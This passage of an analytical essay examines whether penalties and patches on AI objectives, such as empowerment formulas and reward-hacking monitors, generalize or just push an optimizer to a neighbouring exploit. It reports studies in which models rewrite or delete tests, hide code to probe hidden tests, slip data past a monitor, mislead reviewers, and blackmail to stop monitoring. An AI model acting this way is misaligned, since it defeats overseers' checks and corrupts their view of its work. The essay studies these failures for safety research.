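They compared the two objectives on the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment and reward were both higher with the joint objective. In 51 of the layouts (48 per cent), the bystander's empowerment rose during training and ended about 2 per cent above its level with an assistant that acts at random. In the other 55, it ended about 0.6 per cent below that level, a difference that was not statistically significant. These counts come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 52 per cent for the layouts where the bystander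 gained, which seems to swap the two groups.

The user's reward was significantly lower than with the original objective. In the original version of the first grid, both people still did better with the joint assistant than with one that acted at random, but the user's gain was much smaller than with the original objective.

The repaired assistant helped the user less, but it did not find another way to shut the bystander in. This is the closest thing to a test of a patch on an empowerment objective, and at first glance it is evidence against the nearest unblocked strategy argument.

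The user's loss is puzzling. If stepping aside would have helped the user as much as pushing the box, an assistant that valued both people should have stepped aside, and the user would have lost nothing. Either most of the user's gain depended on something that hurt the bystander, or training produced a compromise that was worse than the best available behaviour. The published averages do not distinguish these explanations. If the second is right, a better optimizer would leave both people better off, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument.

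The repair also held for a reason unrelated to the assistants' weakness. The second term of joint empowerment falls whenever the assistant reduces what the bystander's moves can achieve, whether by shutting the hallway, standing in it or freezing the bystander, so nobody needs to think of the methods in advance. A penalty on freezing would have covered only freezing. The result is some evidence for measuring the harm itself instead of listing ways to cause it, at least where designers can measure it.

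The sum protects only one bystander, so a third person in the grid would be as exposed as the bystander was before. Yang and colleagues note that the method would be hard to extend to many bystanders, because the assistant has to know what actions each of them can take. The sum also lets the assistant trade one person's power for another's. Suppose an act raises the user from 3 bits to 6 and lowers the bystander from 2 bits to none. The sum rises from 5 to 6, so the assistant does it. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula for combined power, with ξ = 1, the same act lowers the score from about 1.4 to about 0, because that formula gives so much weight to whoever has least. The grids may have contained few such trades, but a hospital ward would contain many.

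### What good behaviour in a small world is worth

Supporters of empowerment can fairly say that these assistants did well. They opened doors, cleared paths, steadied a spacecraft and left programming decisions to programmers without being told what anyone wanted. When they caused harm, the designers could see it, and a simple change removed most of it. Critics of patching often argue from imagined cases, but the disasters they imagine did not occur in this modest set of tests.

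The nearest unblocked strategy argument applies only in rich domains. Most of these tests used simple ones, so the argument doesn't predict disasters in them. For example, the robot that fetched the key learned by filling in a table that covered every situation in its world.

A patch has to cover the kinds of outcome, so counting actions is not quite the right way to judge how much it must cover. The lunar lander offers six combinations of thrusters at each moment, which allows an astronomical number of possible flights over a thousand moments. But only a few outcomes matter: the craft lands, crashes, flies off the screen or runs out of time. A player who has watched fifty rounds has probably seen them all.

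The earlier calculation for a patch that covers 99 per cent of strategies shows that the strength of the evidence from a clean test depends on how many ways to misbehave the assistant could have found. Suppose a designer thinks it equally likely that her patch covers every bad strategy or that it is leaky, with an independent 1 per cent chance of missing each one. In a world with 10 bad strategies, a leaky patch passes the test about 90 per cent of the time, so a pass raises her confidence that the patch covers everything only from 50 per cent to about 52.5 per cent. In a world with 500, a leaky patch passes less than 1 per cent of the time, so a pass raises her confidence above 99 per cent.

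The hovering copilot and the frozen bystander are more informative than the successes, because when a flaw appears in a tiny world, similar flaws are likely in larger ones. But both cases are evidence against unpatched empowerment objectives, so a supporter could accept them and still believe that good patches would work.

### An experiment that could refute the argument

A better test would keep one patch fixed and make the assistant more capable, or give it more options, until the patch failed or the range of options was large enough for its success to be informative. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have done this with an empowerment objective. The comparison with two to ten blocks comes closest, since it kept the variance estimate fixed while the world grew, but that objective had no patch. Other researchers have increased the optimization pressure on language models trained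 for other objectives.

Disempower-Grid would be a good place to start. An experimenter could take the grid where the assistant learns to freeze the bystander and subtract a fixed penalty for each freeze, just high enough that a briefly trained assistant stops freezing and the bystander does as well as with a random assistant. She would then keep the objective fixed while adding blocks and doors, then new actions such as carrying off the key or locking a room, and while training for longer or letting the assistant plan further ahead.

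At each world size, the experimenter would record how often the assistant freezes the bystander and how often the bystander reaches a goal. The argument predicts that freezing stays rare while the bystander's success falls again, and that the penalty barely reduces the user's empowerment. If the bystander continued to do well as the number of options grew, that would count against the argument, provided that an assistant without the penalty still did harm at every size. Otherwise, harming the bystander might simply no longer increase the user's empowerment in the larger worlds.

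The experimenter would also need to distinguish exploitation from confusion. In the cramped kitchen, the variance assistant did worse than a random one, and a patch might appear to fail for the same reason. To check, she could compute the user's empowerment exactly in a sample of states. If it had risen while the bystander's fell, the assistant had found another strategy. If both had fallen, the estimate was at fault.

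Joint empowerment should be tested the same way but with different additions, since it already covers freezing. The experimenter could add a third person whom the sum leaves out, or a room full of switches that do nothing. An assistant could shut the bystander in that room and keep the bystander's measured empowerment high, provided the measure counts the state of the switches. The experimenter would therefore have to judge harm by whether the bystander reaches a goal, not by the measure the assistant maximizes.

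Such a study would take little compute. Yang and colleagues trained the user, the bystander and the assistant for one layout and one objective in 55 seconds on a single graphics card. Running 110 layouts at six sizes with no patch, with the freezing penalty and with joint empowerment would take 1,980 runs, or about 30 hours at that speed. Larger grids would take longer.

Even a clear failure would be informative, because the argument implies that patches fail as options multiply but doesn't establish how quickly. If the freezing penalty failed after two extra blocks, designers would have little reason to rely on patches of that kind anywhere. If it lasted until the assistant had thousands of distinct ways to interfere, they could reasonably use such patches for assistants with limited powers, and they would have a rough idea of when to stop using them.

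## Whether trained models learn the rule behind a penalty

Another reply is that the nearest unblocked strategy argument holds for hand-written penalties, such as a penalty for freezing the bystander, but not for learned ones. Most modern AI systems learn from examples, and a system that sees enough examples of unwanted behaviour might learn the rule behind them and apply it to cases nobody has listed.

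### From three vases to all vases

One alignment researcher illustrated the idea with a cleaning robot that hurries and breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They add a patch for blue, and it breaks a red one. The researcher proposed treating these patches as examples from which the robot infers what they are all meant to prevent. It should then avoid breaking vases of any colour.

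Even the patch for white vases involves some learning, since the robot has to recognize a white vase in any room and any light. The larger hope was that a system with enough varied patches could infer bans on very different things, such as locking up children. The researcher left open whether any set of examples would be rich enough for that, and whether the system might instead learn to manipulate the people supplying the examples.

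One reader supported the proposal by pointing out that neural networks often correctly classify pictures they have never seen. If a system learned its penalties in the same way, it would also predict high penalties for options similar to a heavily penalized one. Another reader replied that this works only when the rule people want is simpler than the alternatives. "Do not break vases" is simpler than "do not break white vases", so the robot would probably learn the broader rule. But if people reward the robot by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits its experience may be that the button produces the reward. If the robot learned that rule, it would have a reason to seize the button.

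Another objection was that the example is unfair. A child scolded for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking blue ones is allowed, and programmers who know their system would write a fairly general patch from the start. But the child already knows what a vase is and roughly why adults care about vases. The objection therefore assumes that AI systems will have such concepts too, which is more plausible for language models, since they learn from human writing, than for a robot trained from scratch.

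It also matters whether a separate model or the assistant itself learns the rule. If designers train a separate model to recognize bad options and subtract its output from the score, a strong optimizer will search for options that the model misjudges, as happens when developers optimize too hard against a reward model. The designers have then only replaced the list with a classifier whose gaps are harder to see. Designers can instead train the assistant until it no longer tries such options. The reply is stronger in this form, because an assistant that doesn't look for ways around a rule won't find the gaps in it.

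### Whether anyone should build "maximize X except Y"

In his comment on the Arbital page, Paul Christiano calls ad hoc penalties doomed and argues that if people can't explicitly define what they want, they should build systems that don't maximize an explicit definition at all. He suspects that Yudkowsky has less faith than he does in developers' good sense. He also suggests, charitably, that AI researchers who dismiss the nearest unblocked strategy problem may not expect advanced systems to pursue explicit goals.

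Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano might really disagree about whether advanced systems will maximize anything over a rich set of options. Yudkowsky thinks they will. He guessed that Christiano would disagree and point to agents that act on an overseer's approval, an idea MONA also uses. Yudkowsky would bet that those agents will also turn out to maximize something once somebody works out how to build them.

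Empowerment formulas are the kind of goal that Christiano advises against, because each one explicitly defines something people can't fully define. His advice applies less clearly to language models, since nobody writes a goal into them. But reinforcement learning still searches for behaviour that scores highly, and experiments can test whether that search gets around penalties as a maximizer would.

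Yudkowsky's advice to approve actions instead of forbidding them would rule out the hidden copy in the off-switch example, but the assistant could still combine permitted actions. Designers would approve reminding the user of her deadlines and doing her paperwork, but together these could make her dependent on the assistant. Someone also has to decide what each approved category covers, such as whether "giving advice" includes advising the user not to use the off switch. If a model is trained on examples to classify advice, it still has to learn the right rule, and a strong optimizer will look for advice that the model wrongly accepts.

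### Lessons that carried over to new cases

Language models draw broad lessons, including bad ones, from narrow training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected answers. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it eventually cheated nearly every time.

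The researchers then put the models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor the model. In another, it could falsely accuse a human colleague of an offence to expand its own role. The models that had learned to cheat scored clearly worse on a combined measure of such misbehaviour than those that had not. This replicates a finding that researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025.

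The remedy that worked was *inoculation prompting*, which adds a sentence to the training prompts telling the model that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learned to cheat, but its scores on the other tests stayed close to those of models that had never learned to. Apparently, what a model learns from cheating depends on whether the prompt presents it as misbehaviour. However, Jose and Stastny acknowledge that another group found no measurable benefit on the open models it tested.

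Before the reinforcement learning, they also trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. Yet when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models that had not read the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models, where higher is worse. A model may therefore state and defend a rule while later training teaches it something else, so its own account of a penalty is weak evidence that it has learned the rule behind it.

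Documents had more effect when they did not have to replace an association the model already had. The researchers wrote another set that linked reward hacking to judging acts by their consequences, a link the model did not make before. After the model learned to cheat, it judged acts by their consequences much more often when answering ethical questions. The researchers suggest that documents on this scale can add a new association but do not easily replace an old one.

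The best evidence that a remedy can generalize comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to the small model for about 30 minutes and checked the score.

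The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed, then took the geometric mean. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 53 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing one version of a problem and ignoring another.

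For each of the ten problems, the researchers set aside a benchmark that the agents never saw. The top-scoring method beat the untreated model on this hidden benchmark for all ten problems, and the gains persisted when the researchers applied a selected method to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the result did not generalize. This is roughly what one would expect from the vase proposal, since several different examples of a problem taught something that a single example did not.

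The result has limits. For reward hacking, the agents worked on a model of about two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Researchers also already knew how to measure all ten problems. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, an important gap because later training might again reward the model for what the repair had taught it to avoid.

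Some remedies for one kind of reward hacking only partly reduce other kinds. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method in which one model learns to exploit a reward and another learns to detect the exploits. In its experiments, training a model to game programming tasks raised its rate of *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. A remedy trained only against sycophancy lowered the gaming of programming tasks by about a fifth, from 61.3 to 48.2 per cent.

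### A penalty that moved cheating to a neighbour

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) produced a nearest unblocked strategy in a language model. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as writing 3 × 5 + 7 when given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22. It submitted both its solution and the test that checked it, and earned full reward if the solution passed. It could therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, deleting the check that each number appeared exactly once, or swapping in an easier problem.

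The model was Qwen3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. After preliminary training that made cheating appear more consistently, it cheated in 4.7 per cent of its answers. In 2.0 per cent it used a test that always passes, and in 1.6 per cent it deleted the number check. The researchers then began reinforcement learning with a monitor that recognized only the tests that always pass. Without a penalty, the model came to use such tests in most of its answers. With a penalty, it never used them but deleted the number check in about 26 per cent of its answers.

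The size of the penalty made little difference, as the argument predicts once a penalty is large enough to make the original option unattractive. Anyone relying on the monitor would have concluded that the model had stopped cheating.

A much smaller model did the same in six simple tasks. In one, it answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and it earned a small bonus for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor recognized all of these words except "indeed". With a penalty on the words the monitor caught, the model learned to use "indeed", for example by answering that a banana is indeed yellow.

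The penalty may have taught the larger model a general rule, such as "do not tamper with the test". Any such reluctance had to survive while the reward still favoured the other ways of cheating. At a rate of 1.6 per cent, the model would delete the number check in about 160 of 10,000 answers, and training would reinforce those that scored better than average. If a general reluctance had cut the rate to one in a million, the chance of seeing even one case in 10,000 answers would be only about 1 per cent, and training would almost certainly have had no such answers to reinforce. A learned rule can therefore protect against neighbouring strategies if it is strong enough to stop the model from trying them.

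Ward and colleagues' experiments show that a penalty can have this effect and that a larger penalty doesn't prevent it. But they chose tasks and monitors in which the effect occurs, and they did not measure how often it occurs in ordinary training.

They propose a method that does not change the reward. Before reinforcement learning, they add two sets of extra neurons to the model. When the monitor flags an answer, training adjusts only one of the sets, and otherwise it adjusts both. After training, they delete the set that learned from the flagged answers. They also train the other set on its own, using programming problems that offer no chance to cheat, so that it works without the deleted set.

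Before the deletion, up to 38 per cent of the model's answers used tests that always pass. Afterwards it hardly cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model on a version of the game where cheating was impossible. The monitor still detected only one way of cheating, yet other ways never became common. The researchers attribute this to the model already having an easy cheat that earned full reward, so it gained little by trying others. If so, it did not need a general concept of cheating.

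An experiment with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, is better evidence of generalization. The researchers trained it on recorded attempts at programming tasks, half of which involved cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating ones. After they deleted the set of neurons that had learned from the labelled cases, the model did not try to cheat on any of 99 new tasks, even when the prompt told it to. The original model cheated on about 30 per cent of them under the same prompt. The fix worked on unlabelled cheating as well as labelled cheating. But the labelled cases were a random sample of all the cheating, which makes the test easier than generalizing from white vases to blue ones, and the researchers trained only one model with each method.

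Capable models can also look for ways around a rule that they have only read. Chen and colleagues forbade their agents to use benchmark data in training, and a monitor had to approve the code for each method before the agent could run it. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would raise its score. In ten, it made training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to get the data past the monitor. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating.

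The monitor worked much like a list of permitted actions, and it was effective. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its problem, by luckily resubmitting a method that already worked. But 97.6 per cent of the attempts involved no detected cheating, and the researchers point out that these agents were not trying hard to evade detection. An agent trained harder to maximise its score would test the approver more severely.

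### Results that do not settle the question

A model that passes a test after a remedy may have learned the rule, or the test may have missed bad behavior that remains. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the difference between these outcomes can be large. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of programs with undisclosed security flaws and ordinary helpful conversations. Training on the flawed programs alone makes these models give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and one proposed remedy is to dilute the programs with good examples.

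The researchers asked general questions, such as what the model would wish for if it had one wish. They asked each question twice, once in the ordinary way and once with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, as in the training data. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

| Share of flawed programs in training | GPT-4o, ordinary questions | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, ordinary questions | GPT-4.1, code format |
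|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

In a similar experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7 per cent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip. The same kind of hidden problem remained after training on flawed programs and then on up to 10,000 helpful examples.

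Inoculation prompting has this weakness too. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the version of the number game that Ward and colleagues used, two language models learned to cheat almost every time when the prompt hinted that cheating would work, but the cheating almost disappeared once the researchers removed the hint. Ward and colleagues found that inoculation prompting reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions similar in form to an inoculation prompt could bring misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, or on examples that include reasoning, weakened this effect but didn't remove it. Researchers therefore can't infer from a low rate of cheating without the hint how the model will respond to prompts that resemble it.

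Evidence from the most capable models is harder to interpret because outsiders usually see only the finished system. The AI evaluation organization METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

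METR usually estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. When it counted cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11 hours. When it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was about 71 hours, and when it counted them as successes, it was more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures reliable. They show how much a score can depend on whether the evaluator notices cheating. Because METR did not compare versions of the model trained with and without penalties, the results can't show whether penalties reduced the cheating, moved it elsewhere or did nothing. Penalizing visible signs of misbehaviour can hide the misbehaviour instead of ending it, and METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer such signs.

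Developers can also remove the opportunity to cheat. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward, which usually require changing what earns points, from gaps in the learning environment, which require fixing bugs or enforcing unstated limits. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes repairs to the environment. Models learning to program had found the official fix in a project's version history or copied the finished code from a build folder or a parallel directory, so the developers deleted these copies and protected the test files from changes that could affect the score.

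These repairs work like the protected level that Lenat added to Eurisko. They hold however capable the model is, as long as no other copy exists, but they don't teach it to avoid copying. A model that found another copy would have the same reason to use it. Jose and Stastny trained models on a version of their programming tasks with the loopholes closed, and those models did not learn to cheat or become broadly misaligned. Closing loopholes during training can therefore keep a model from learning to cheat, even if it doesn't teach the model to avoid loopholes.

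### From cheating on tests to power over people

None of these models learned to maximize human power. Developers train language models on things they can score easily, such as the next word, a person's rating or the result of a programming test, and nobody can yet compute a measure of human power for an ordinary conversation. Human power also has no second, more trustworthy check, such as programming tests the model can't change. Researchers who study reward hacking prefer tasks with such a check because comparing the two results reveals cheating.

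The number-game result probably carries over best, since it depends only on the reward continuing to favour the neighbouring behaviour. If an assistant were trained to maximize a user's measured power and its designers penalized disabling the off switch, it would still earn a higher score by talking her out of using the switch. If it tried this during training, the reward would reinforce the behaviour.

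There is also reason to expect a language model to do better than the robots in the grid worlds. Its training on human writing has already given it some idea of what it means to undermine someone's control, and a few varied examples might be enough to connect the penalty to that idea. The robots learned by filling in a table, so they have no such idea. But people agree much more about what counts as cheating on a test than about when advice becomes manipulation. Examples of manipulation would therefore contradict one another more often, and the model would have to settle on a rule that people have not agreed on.

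The reply helps least with an assistant that plans with an explicit formula, such as the one Heitzig and Potham describe. Such an assistant has no trained habit that could stop it from considering a strategy close to the blocked one, so a learned rule can affect its choices only as a term in the score or a filter on the options. Its search would then favour any harmful option that the term or filter failed to penalise or exclude.

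Researchers could test the reply with the off-switch example. They would penalize a language-model assistant in training for disabling the switch and for talking the user out of using it. They would not penalize making her dependent on the assistant or keeping a hidden copy running elsewhere, much as Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden. They would have to keep rewarding measured power during training, including any gained through the unpenalized strategies. Otherwise the assistant might avoid those strategies only because it had no reason to use them. If it still avoided both after long training, while an assistant trained without penalties used them, it would have learned more from the penalties than a list of forbidden strategies.
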